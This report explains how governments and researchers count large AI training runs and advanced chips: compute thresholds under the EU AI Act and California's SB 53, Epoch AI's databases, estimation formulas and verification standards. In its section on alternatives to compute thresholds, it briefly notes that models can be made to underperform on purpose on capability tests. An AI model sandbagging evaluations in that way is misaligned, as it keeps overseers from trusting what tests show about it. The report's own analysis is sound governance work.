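# Measuring what share of large AI training runs and advanced chips is accounted for

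## What it means to account for training runs and chips

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers. Its developer sets those numbers through training, in which software adjusts them repeatedly as it processes text, images or other data. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Governments and researchers who want to know who is building powerful AI have therefore begun to count large training runs and the advanced chips they require. Accounting for a run means establishing that it happened, roughly how big it was and who carried it out. Accounting for a chip means establishing who owns it and where it is. Nobody can do this for every run or chip, so the practical question is what share governments and researchers can account for, and on what evidence.

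Three bodies do much of the counting. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps public databases of AI models and chips. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives notifications from the developers of the largest models under the EU's AI Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both military and civilian uses, including advanced AI chips.

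### Why count computing power

Building an AI model takes computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked dataset at almost no cost, but a chip can only be in one place at a time, and two customers cannot use the same capacity at once.

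Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Amazon's cloud business that draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site like that needs a building, a grid connection and permits, all of which leave records, and it is usually visible from above.

Good sales figures from a handful of firms are enough to estimate most of the world's stock of AI chips, because the supply chain is so concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a few companies design the chips, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines used to manufacture them. Nvidia designed about half of the chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips provided over 66% of the combined computing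 power. The main exception to this concentration is Huawei, with roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Export controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain, and a count based on TSMC's current output would miss its chips.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. A more common problem is that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and much AI compute goes into inference (running finished models for users) rather than training new ones. The two shares therefore need separate measurement, because even a complete inventory of chips would not identify the training runs. A complete inventory of large runs would also leave out some specialised models that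 may pose serious risks after very little training compute.

### The units

A **FLOP** is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25 is one FLOP. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assignments, which store a number. "FLOPS" or "FLOP/s" means the number of operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), an H100 rated at 989 trillion operations per second can do at most about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

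Training runs fall well short of the chips' rated speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical performance in large runs at 30–50% of the rated speed. At 40%, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, one of the sizes at which legal duties begin.

**Training compute** is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Records* treats Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, as one of the best-documented recent models. Meta reported that training it took about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Multiplying those hours by the chip's rated speed, and assuming 40% of that speed in practice, gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A second estimate, which doesn't use chip data, applies the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per adjustable number in the model per fragment of text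 in the training data. With 70 billion adjustable numbers and 2 trillion fragments, that gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%, which is close for this kind of work.

A **training run** is one continuous or staged use of chips to train a model. Runs are harder to count when training is staged. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by training its earlier V3 model further. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the pair as one, because only V3 began with a new run. Counting every released variant would give two. Either rule can work, as long as the same rule applies to both the list and the total it is measured against.

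An **H100-equivalent** is the computing power of one H100, a unit used to add up chips of different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts a chip to this unit by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. This conversion uses the chips' specifications, and actual performance can be better or worse.

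### Coverage as a fraction

Coverage is the share of a defined population that a list accounts for:

*coverage = runs in the population that are on the list ÷ all runs in the population*

For compute-weighted coverage, each run counts in proportion to its training compute:

*compute-weighted coverage = training compute of the runs on the list ÷ training compute of all runs in the population*

The same fractions work for chips, with H100-equivalents as the weight.

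The numerator comes from the list, after duplicates and entries outside the population are removed. The denominator cannot come from the list, however long it is. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models, and Epoch AI had found or estimated a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. That percentage does not measure the database's coverage of the world's training runs, because a model that its developer never revealed is in neither number.

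So the total has to be an estimate, and the choice of estimate can greatly change the measured share. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take about a quarter of a year to go from sale to use. If a register listed 8 million H100-equivalents, all of them running, it would cover 40% of chips sold or 50% of chips in operation. Uncertainty about the total makes a bigger difference. In most of the ranges Epoch AI gives for its chip estimates, the high end is about twice the low end. If the number sold could be anything from 14 to 28 million, the register would cover somewhere between 29% and 57% of chips sold, even if every entry in it were correct.

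The choice between counting and weighting matters just as much. Suppose there are exactly ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. In units of 10^25 FLOP, their sizes are 60, 20, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 100. Three lists of these runs would score as follows.

| What the list contains | Coverage by count | Compute-weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every run except the largest | 90% | 40% |
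| The eight smallest runs | 80% | 20% |
| The two largest runs | 20% | 80% |

The ten runs are imaginary, but their lopsided sizes follow a real pattern. Epoch AI found that since 2010 a small number of models have been near the top in training compute, with many more far below. Its data cover "notable" models, those that were state of the art, highly cited or otherwise important. In a typical year, only three of them used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

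Neither measure is right for every purpose, so it makes sense to publish both. If each run above a threshold carries the same legal duty, the plain count is the natural measure, because missing a small run matters as much as missing a large one. If the worry is about the most capable systems, weighting by compute is more suitable, because more compute has generally meant more capability. But the weighted figure depends heavily on estimates for a few large runs, and these can be poor. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Epoch AI had to work from second-hand reports about hardware and training time. It labels estimates of this kind speculative, meaning the true value could plausibly be about 31 times higher or lower. Even a much smaller error can change the weighted figure substantially. If the largest run in the ten-run world were really 30 units instead of 60, the compute-weighted coverage of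 the list that omits it would be 57% instead of 40%, while coverage by count would stay at 90%.

The share of chips accounted for also depends on whether it is measured by number or by computing power. A register that listed a million H100s and missed a million TPUv7s would cover half of those chips by number but only 30% of their computing power.

### Documented, registered, verified

A coverage figure also depends on the standard for counting a run or chip as accounted for. The three common standards suit different users.

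**Publicly documented** means that anyone can establish the run's existence and approximate training compute from open sources. Epoch AI's staff watch the news, company releases and benchmark results, and according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* they add prominent models within days, though less prominent ones may take months. Researchers who follow trends can tolerate these delays and the errors in the compute estimates. Even estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three, but compute in the largest runs has been growing 4.6-fold a year, so such an error amounts to less than a year's growth.

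Public evidence about chips is less detailed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) uses company disclosures and analysts' estimates to divide the world's chips among large companies and groups of customers. It gives a total for each owner but does not trace individual chips to buildings. It also does not show who uses the chips, since most leading AI developers rent at least some of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately from ownership, but for only five developers.

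**Registered** means that the developer has reported the run to a public authority. A regulator needs this because a duty has to fall on a named company, and because a threefold error in a run's estimated compute can put it on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of it becoming known that the model will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine such providers for breaching their duties under the Act. However, the notifications are companies' own accounts of their models, and they miss any company that doesn't report. For chips, Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry as one policy option.

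A declaration is **verified** when someone other than the party that made it has checked it, for instance by counting the chips in a data centre or comparing a declared run with records of how the chips were running. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, treat checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones as separate problems. One method they discuss is concordance, which means measuring training compute in two ways and seeing whether the results agree. The two calculations for Llama 2-70B agree, but both start from figures that Meta published. Comparing them could therefore reveal an arithmetic error, but not a consistent set of false figures. For undeclared runs, where a checker has no figures to compare, Erben and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters.

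Export officials need verified records the most, because a smuggler's paperwork will name an acceptable buyer and destination. Even when a chip is at its recorded location, someone else may be using it remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* for 16 November 2026 announced a rule on such remote access, aimed at arrangements that use data centres in third countries to get around US restrictions.

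A training run or chip can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A company that publishes a full technical paper on a model but never offers the model in the EU has no duty to notify the Commission. Another company can notify the Commission of a model before the public has heard of it. Inspectors could count the chips in a building without learning about any of the training runs there. Each standard therefore needs its own figure, and the shares cannot simply be added together.

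Funders want a milestone that an outsider can check, such as a list that covers 90% of training runs above a threshold. NASA has a similar 90% goal for finding large near-Earth asteroids. If a grant agreement used that wording, the recipient could meet it with press releases, companies' declarations or inspections, which have very different costs. If there were ten such runs, the recipient could also meet it by listing nine and missing the largest.

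## Deciding which training runs to count

To measure coverage of training runs, governments and researchers must first decide how large a run must be to count and which computation to include in its size. Public databases and laws differ on these choices, so a model can be counted under one and not another.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold stays at the same amount of training compute until someone changes it. Three are in common use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) calls a model large-scale if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and its provider takes on extra safety duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at the largest AI developers, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law's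 text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in integer arithmetic.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose and so covered by this part of the Act. To qualify, a model must also be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP would therefore be large-scale under Epoch AI's definition but not general-purpose under the Commission's. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it because several of its examples below 10^23 were research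 models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative.

As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more runs. Epoch AI has measured 4.6-fold annual growth, a rate at which the largest run becomes ten times larger in about 18 months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, dates the EU's 10^25 threshold to 2023, and three years of growth at that rate multiplies compute by 97. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a similar estimate in November 2026 when he objected to a proposed US cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the cutoff about 100 times below leading models, which take roughly 10^27 FLOP.

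The number of runs that have crossed the threshold is much harder to estimate. In 2025 Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007. A list's coverage can also fall even if its compilers work as well as before, because the models that newly cross the threshold are further from the frontier each year, and less prominent models take longer to document.

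A relative threshold rises as developers train larger models. Epoch AI labels a model "frontier" by its rank in training compute at release, but it has given two cut-offs. *Data on AI Models* uses the top 10, while Epoch AI's definitions of its database fields use the top 5 and report 138 frontier models out of 3,731. Anyone who cites frontier models from this database needs to say which cut-off they used.

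Counting runs by rank, such as the top 10, keeps the focus on the largest runs as compute grows, but it requires knowing about everyone's runs. If a developer keeps one very large run secret, a list based on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP omits only that run. A top-10 list omits it and also wrongly includes the model that should rank eleventh. Ranking models at release also leaves out any model that its developer never releases.

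Relative thresholds are awkward for regulators too, because a developer can't be sure in advance whether its run will qualify. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU's threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and considered setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. They warned that leading developers could then move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They recommended raising the fixed threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

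Neither law adjusts its threshold automatically. The Commission can change the EU figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's plans for the year, but Bertuzzi reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition, considering, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model qualifies. Changing the definition would take a new law because, according to a California Assembly analysis, amendments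 to the bill removed the Attorney General's power to adjust its scope by regulation.

To track coverage over several years, it makes sense to report one figure for runs above a fixed threshold, so that the years are comparable, and another for each year's ten largest runs, to show whether the list still includes frontier runs.

### What to add up

Developers train a large model in several stages. Pre-training teaches it general patterns from a very large dataset and usually takes most of the compute. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or software score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the training data may be synthetic, meaning that a model generated it. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

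Epoch AI defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. SB 53 covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The European Commission has a broader rule for the 10^25 threshold, under which providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

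| Computation | Epoch AI | European Commission, 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but fits under fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not specified | Counts unless the data are public | Not specified |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Not specified | Does not count | Not specified |
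| Failed experiments | Not specified | Do not count | Not specified |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't count the computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public material. Failed experiments don't count either, because they improve the model only through what people learned from them.

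For some models these choices barely matter. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek's R1, the stages after pre-training took about 20% of total compute. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, is the extreme case. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took only about 10^11, so a count limited to parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of the computation.

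Erben and colleagues, who were advising the Commission, would have settled some cases differently. They recommended leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, since the same dataset can train many models. When a developer combines several models into one, they would count only the largest component, although they acknowledged that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. For ten models each trained with 10^25 FLOP, their rule gives 10^25 FLOP, whereas under the Commission's guidelines the developer adds up all ten and gets 10^26.

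Distillation is especially hard to classify. According to one law firm's reading, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a distilled model inherits the compute of its larger teacher model when a provider tests whether it is general-purpose. But the annex to the guidelines excludes the teacher's training from cumulative compute. The Commission also treats a provider's own later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a company's distilled version might not count as a new model. A list that records teacher and student separately and links them can accommodate either reading.

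Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold instead. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If it knows the original figure, the limit is 10^25 FLOP and it doesn't become a provider. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company becomes the provider of a new model with its own duty to notify. Whether the modification adds a model to the count therefore depends on what the company knows about the original's training compute.

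SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis, the threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, compared with 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs for an original model. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. On a plain reading, even a lightly fine-tuned version of a model above 10^26 operations is itself a frontier model, so a count of models could include many that share one original run.

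### Estimating compute and converting it into chips

There are two standard formulas for estimating training compute. The hardware-based formula, in the Commission's notation, is:

*C = N × L × H × U*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the chip's rated speed in FLOP per second and *U* the utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice. The architecture-based formula needs no information about chips:

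*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Epoch AI used these two calculations for the Llama 2-70B estimates in the previous section, 7.7 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The results would match if utilisation were 43.5% instead of the assumed 40%. Using the wrong inputs is a bigger risk. Meta reported 3.3 million chip-hours in total, but only about half went into this model, so using the total would almost double the hardware-based estimate. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these *P* should include only the active parameters. The rated speed must also match the number format, because chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit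 numbers as with 16-bit ones.

Even with the right inputs, the estimates are approximate. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. A model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold.

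Generating synthetic data can also take more computation than training on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a model writes 100 samples of equal length and then trains on 10 of them, generation takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60, so this stage is more than four times as large when generation is counted.

The hardware formula can also convert a threshold into chip-years. At 989 trillion FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 chip-years.

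| Training compute | H100s needed for one year | H100s needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 320,000 |

The number of chips a training run needs depends heavily on utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%, so performing 10^26 FLOP in a year could take between 5,300 and 16,000 H100s. They also note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis by July 2024. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could reach the EU threshold in three days and California's in about a month.

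### One model on both sides of a threshold

A hypothetical company uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a new model and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It uses another 3 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data with a teacher model, which itself took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Abandoned runs took a further 2 × 10^24. Whether the new model exceeds 10^25 FLOP depends on which of this compute the rule counts.

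| What the total includes | Total, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 | No |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 8 | No |
| The Commission's cumulative compute | 11 | Yes |
| The Commission's cumulative compute, if the company publishes the synthetic data | 8 | No |
| Everything, including abandoned runs and the teacher's training | 53 | Yes |

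Publishing the synthetic data would bring the model back below the EU threshold, even though the model itself would not change. The different definitions also make lists harder to compare. The total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP under Epoch AI's definition, so a researcher who checked the company's notification to the Commission against that figure might wrongly conclude that the company did not need to notify. A list should record each component of the total separately where the information exists, because nobody can convert a total from one rule to another without the components.

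### Whether compute is the right criterion

A major practical advantage of using compute as a criterion is that developers can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments can therefore ask for a risk assessment before a run begins. The paper adds that the burden would be small, since only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and they do so once or twice a year. Erben and colleagues cite evidence that compute is also linked to performance. In a comparison of 231 language models, larger runs generally produced models that were better at predicting text.

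The alternatives also have problems. Developers can run capability tests only after training, and they can make a model underperform on purpose. A threshold in dollars would need regular adjustment because computation gets cheaper each year, by a factor of about 1.35 in the estimate Erben and colleagues use. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count spending on salaries and experiments.

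Critics argue that capability depends less and less on pre-training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability every year. Distillation can give a small model much of a large model's ability, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. Developers can also use more inference compute, for example by having a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that if a capability requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, extra inference compute might reduce that to 10^24, which is well below both legal thresholds.

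That hundredfold reduction is an unmeasured illustration of what may be possible. More direct evidence comes from a study that Erben and colleagues cite, in which extra training raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% using about 2% as much compute as the original run. But that was a single test, and small models still seemed to lack the broader reasoning ability of larger ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if each increase in scale brings smaller gains, developers with little compute may eventually get close to the frontier.

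Erben and colleagues accept that a fixed amount of compute won't correspond to a fixed level of capability. They argue that thresholds can still identify the most advanced models, because later improvements build on pre-training and developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate smaller models that pose serious risks, even if they fall below the threshold. *Beyond Training* also supports keeping compute thresholds as a first screen for potentially capable models.

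The defence would fail if developers stopped starting large training runs and instead improved old models with little compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, though they admitted that a year earlier they would not have predicted how much compute DeepSeek used after pre-training. Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models suggests that developers still found large runs worthwhile in late 2026.

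*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines training and inference compute as a weighted sum of their logarithms. This might track capability better, but it would be hard to use in a register of runs. Inference compute depends on how people use a model and can change long after training ends, so the developer would have no final figure to report.

Training compute is still a workable way to decide which runs to count, but 90% coverage of runs above 10^26 FLOP does not mean 90% coverage of dangerous models. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that becomes dangerous through heavy use of inference would be missing from both the list of accounted-for runs and the total number of runs.

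## Counting training runs from public documents

Anyone can count training runs from papers, company announcements, news reports and model cards (fact sheets that developers publish with their models). Epoch AI keeps the largest public database built from such sources, and other published counts draw on it. Its usefulness for counting large runs depends on how models are added and how much their developers disclose.

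### How a model gets into the database

Epoch AI finds new models through staff monitoring and a weekly automated web search. To find older models, staff went through literature reviews, conference papers, histories of the field and earlier datasets. Outsiders can also report missing models.

Epoch AI includes a model in its database if reliable documents show that it existed, if it learned from data and if someone actually trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. The database has no minimum model size, so it includes both early laboratory experiments and the largest commercial models.

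Epoch AI then marks some models as notable. A model qualifies if it

- advanced the state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
- cost more than $1 million to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- had more than a million monthly users
- has more than 5,000 citations
- had comparable historical importance, or seemed equally notable to Epoch AI's staff.

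Epoch AI's pages disagree on one of these tests: its general description of the data sets the bar at 1,000 citations.

Epoch AI recommends its subset of notable models for data analysis, but that subset is a poor basis for counting runs above a low threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable, so counting only notable models would have missed more than half of the runs in the database. Epoch AI's rule for model families can also lower the count, because each size of a model may have had its own training run above the threshold. When a developer releases several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that took the most compute and adds the others only if they are notable themselves.

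Epoch AI's coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation. That suits a count of the largest runs, which have mostly produced language models. A bigger problem is that Epoch AI can take months to add a model, though it adds the most prominent releases within days. Developers also announce models some time after training them. A count for the latest half-year is therefore provisional, especially at a low threshold, where more of the models are obscure.

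### How complete the entries are

For each model, Epoch AI tries to record the facts needed to estimate its training compute. In November 2026, many of these were missing.

| Information | Models with an entry, out of 3,731 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
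| Utilisation | 63 | 2% |

The hardware-based formula uses the number of chips, training time and utilisation. Epoch AI needs the first two unless the developer has published total chip-hours. Few entries have all three inputs, and Epoch AI usually has to assume the utilisation, so the 1,429 compute figures include many estimates.

The 38% is the share of models in Epoch AI's database that have a compute figure, not the share of the world's training runs that the database covers. Deleting the 2,302 models without a compute figure would raise it to 100% without adding a single run. The figure can even fall as coverage improves. If Epoch AI found 500 more models but couldn't estimate their compute, it would drop to 34%.

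The 38% is also weak evidence about large runs, because it covers models of every size and age. Among notable models from 2023 that had their own new training run, Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of 70, or 63%.

Epoch AI marks 521 models, or 14% of its database, as possibly above 10^23 FLOP. The figure includes models that may have reached the threshold as well as those that did, so it is best treated as a count of known candidates.

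Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of about 30). Since June 2024, it has defined these ranges as 90% confidence intervals, so even if the labels are accurate, about one true value in ten should fall outside its range. Each model's label applies to the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size. This is usually compute, but a researcher who drops all "Speculative" entries may occasionally exclude a model whose compute is well known.

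### Runs above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, with its reasons for including each one. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list is well out of date. For a current count, a researcher would need to filter Epoch AI's downloadable database files, which it updated in November 2026.

The list is still useful because it shows which sources a count at this level depends on. Epoch AI first reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find models from less familiar developers, it searched benchmark results and public rankings, including Chinese ones, for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face,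 a site where developers share models.

This search finds good models more reliably than it finds large runs. If a little-known developer used 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and produced a mediocre model, the model's scores would not have attracted attention.

The 33 estimates rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Main basis for the estimate | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
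| Parameter count and dataset size | 7 | Llama 3.1-405B |
| Chips and training time | 3 | Grok-3 |
| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | GPT-4o |
| Training cost, or the developer's comparison with another model | 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Speculation from related models, performance or the developer's resources | 10 | o3 |

Only one of the 33 totals came directly from a developer. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for eight of the ten speculative entries, judging only that they were probably above the threshold.

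To estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI starts with other models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating training compute to score, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. It takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. Because newer models get better results from the same compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which also improve their answers by using more compute when they run.

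Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. An error that size is tolerable for plotting a trend, but it can easily move a model across a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. Two of the seven published test results would have put a model on the list by mistake, and none would have wrongly left one off. Seven results are too few to establish a bias, but they are a reason to treat benchmark-based entries near the threshold with caution. Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would drop off the list if that figure were 2.2 times too high.

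An imprecise estimate can still settle whether a model belongs in the count. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The range is ninefold, but all of it is above the threshold of 10^25. Inflection-2.5 is a much less clear case, although its developer gave the seemingly precise figure of 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Epoch AI listed the model at 10^25 anyway, because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much compute.

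Epoch AI also named 22 models, including video generators such as Kling and Seedance, that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Video developers share no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared video models with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It included OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 because users preferred their output and both companies had the chips for a larger run.

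There may also be some double counting. Epoch AI's rule is to count a model and its later variants once, but o1, o3 and GPT-4o have separate entries. Epoch AI thinks o1 and o3 probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they build on GPT-4o itself, the three entries share one original training run.

The list puts only two models above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Neither developer reported its model's total training compute. Epoch AI considers the Grok-3 estimate fairly precise but gives a probable range for Claude Opus 4 of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may fall below the threshold. In a later summary, Epoch AI named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

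That makes three named models, and the true number by late 2026 is probably much higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. David Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models in November 2026 is also twice the estimate for Grok 4, which suggests that public estimates have fallen behind the largest runs.

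### What developers no longer publish

*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes, training duration or training code for several of the most resource-intensive models. Companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

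The chapter uses Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent count, but it does show how missing information can distort a trend. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates the real growth because the leading developers have stopped reporting them.

Stanford HAI is more optimistic about training compute because researchers can estimate it without the developer's help. They can, but the estimates get worse as developers disclose less. The two standard formulas use parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times. When these are missing, researchers have to rely on benchmark scores, costs and guesses about a company's resources, as Epoch AI did for most of its 33 models.

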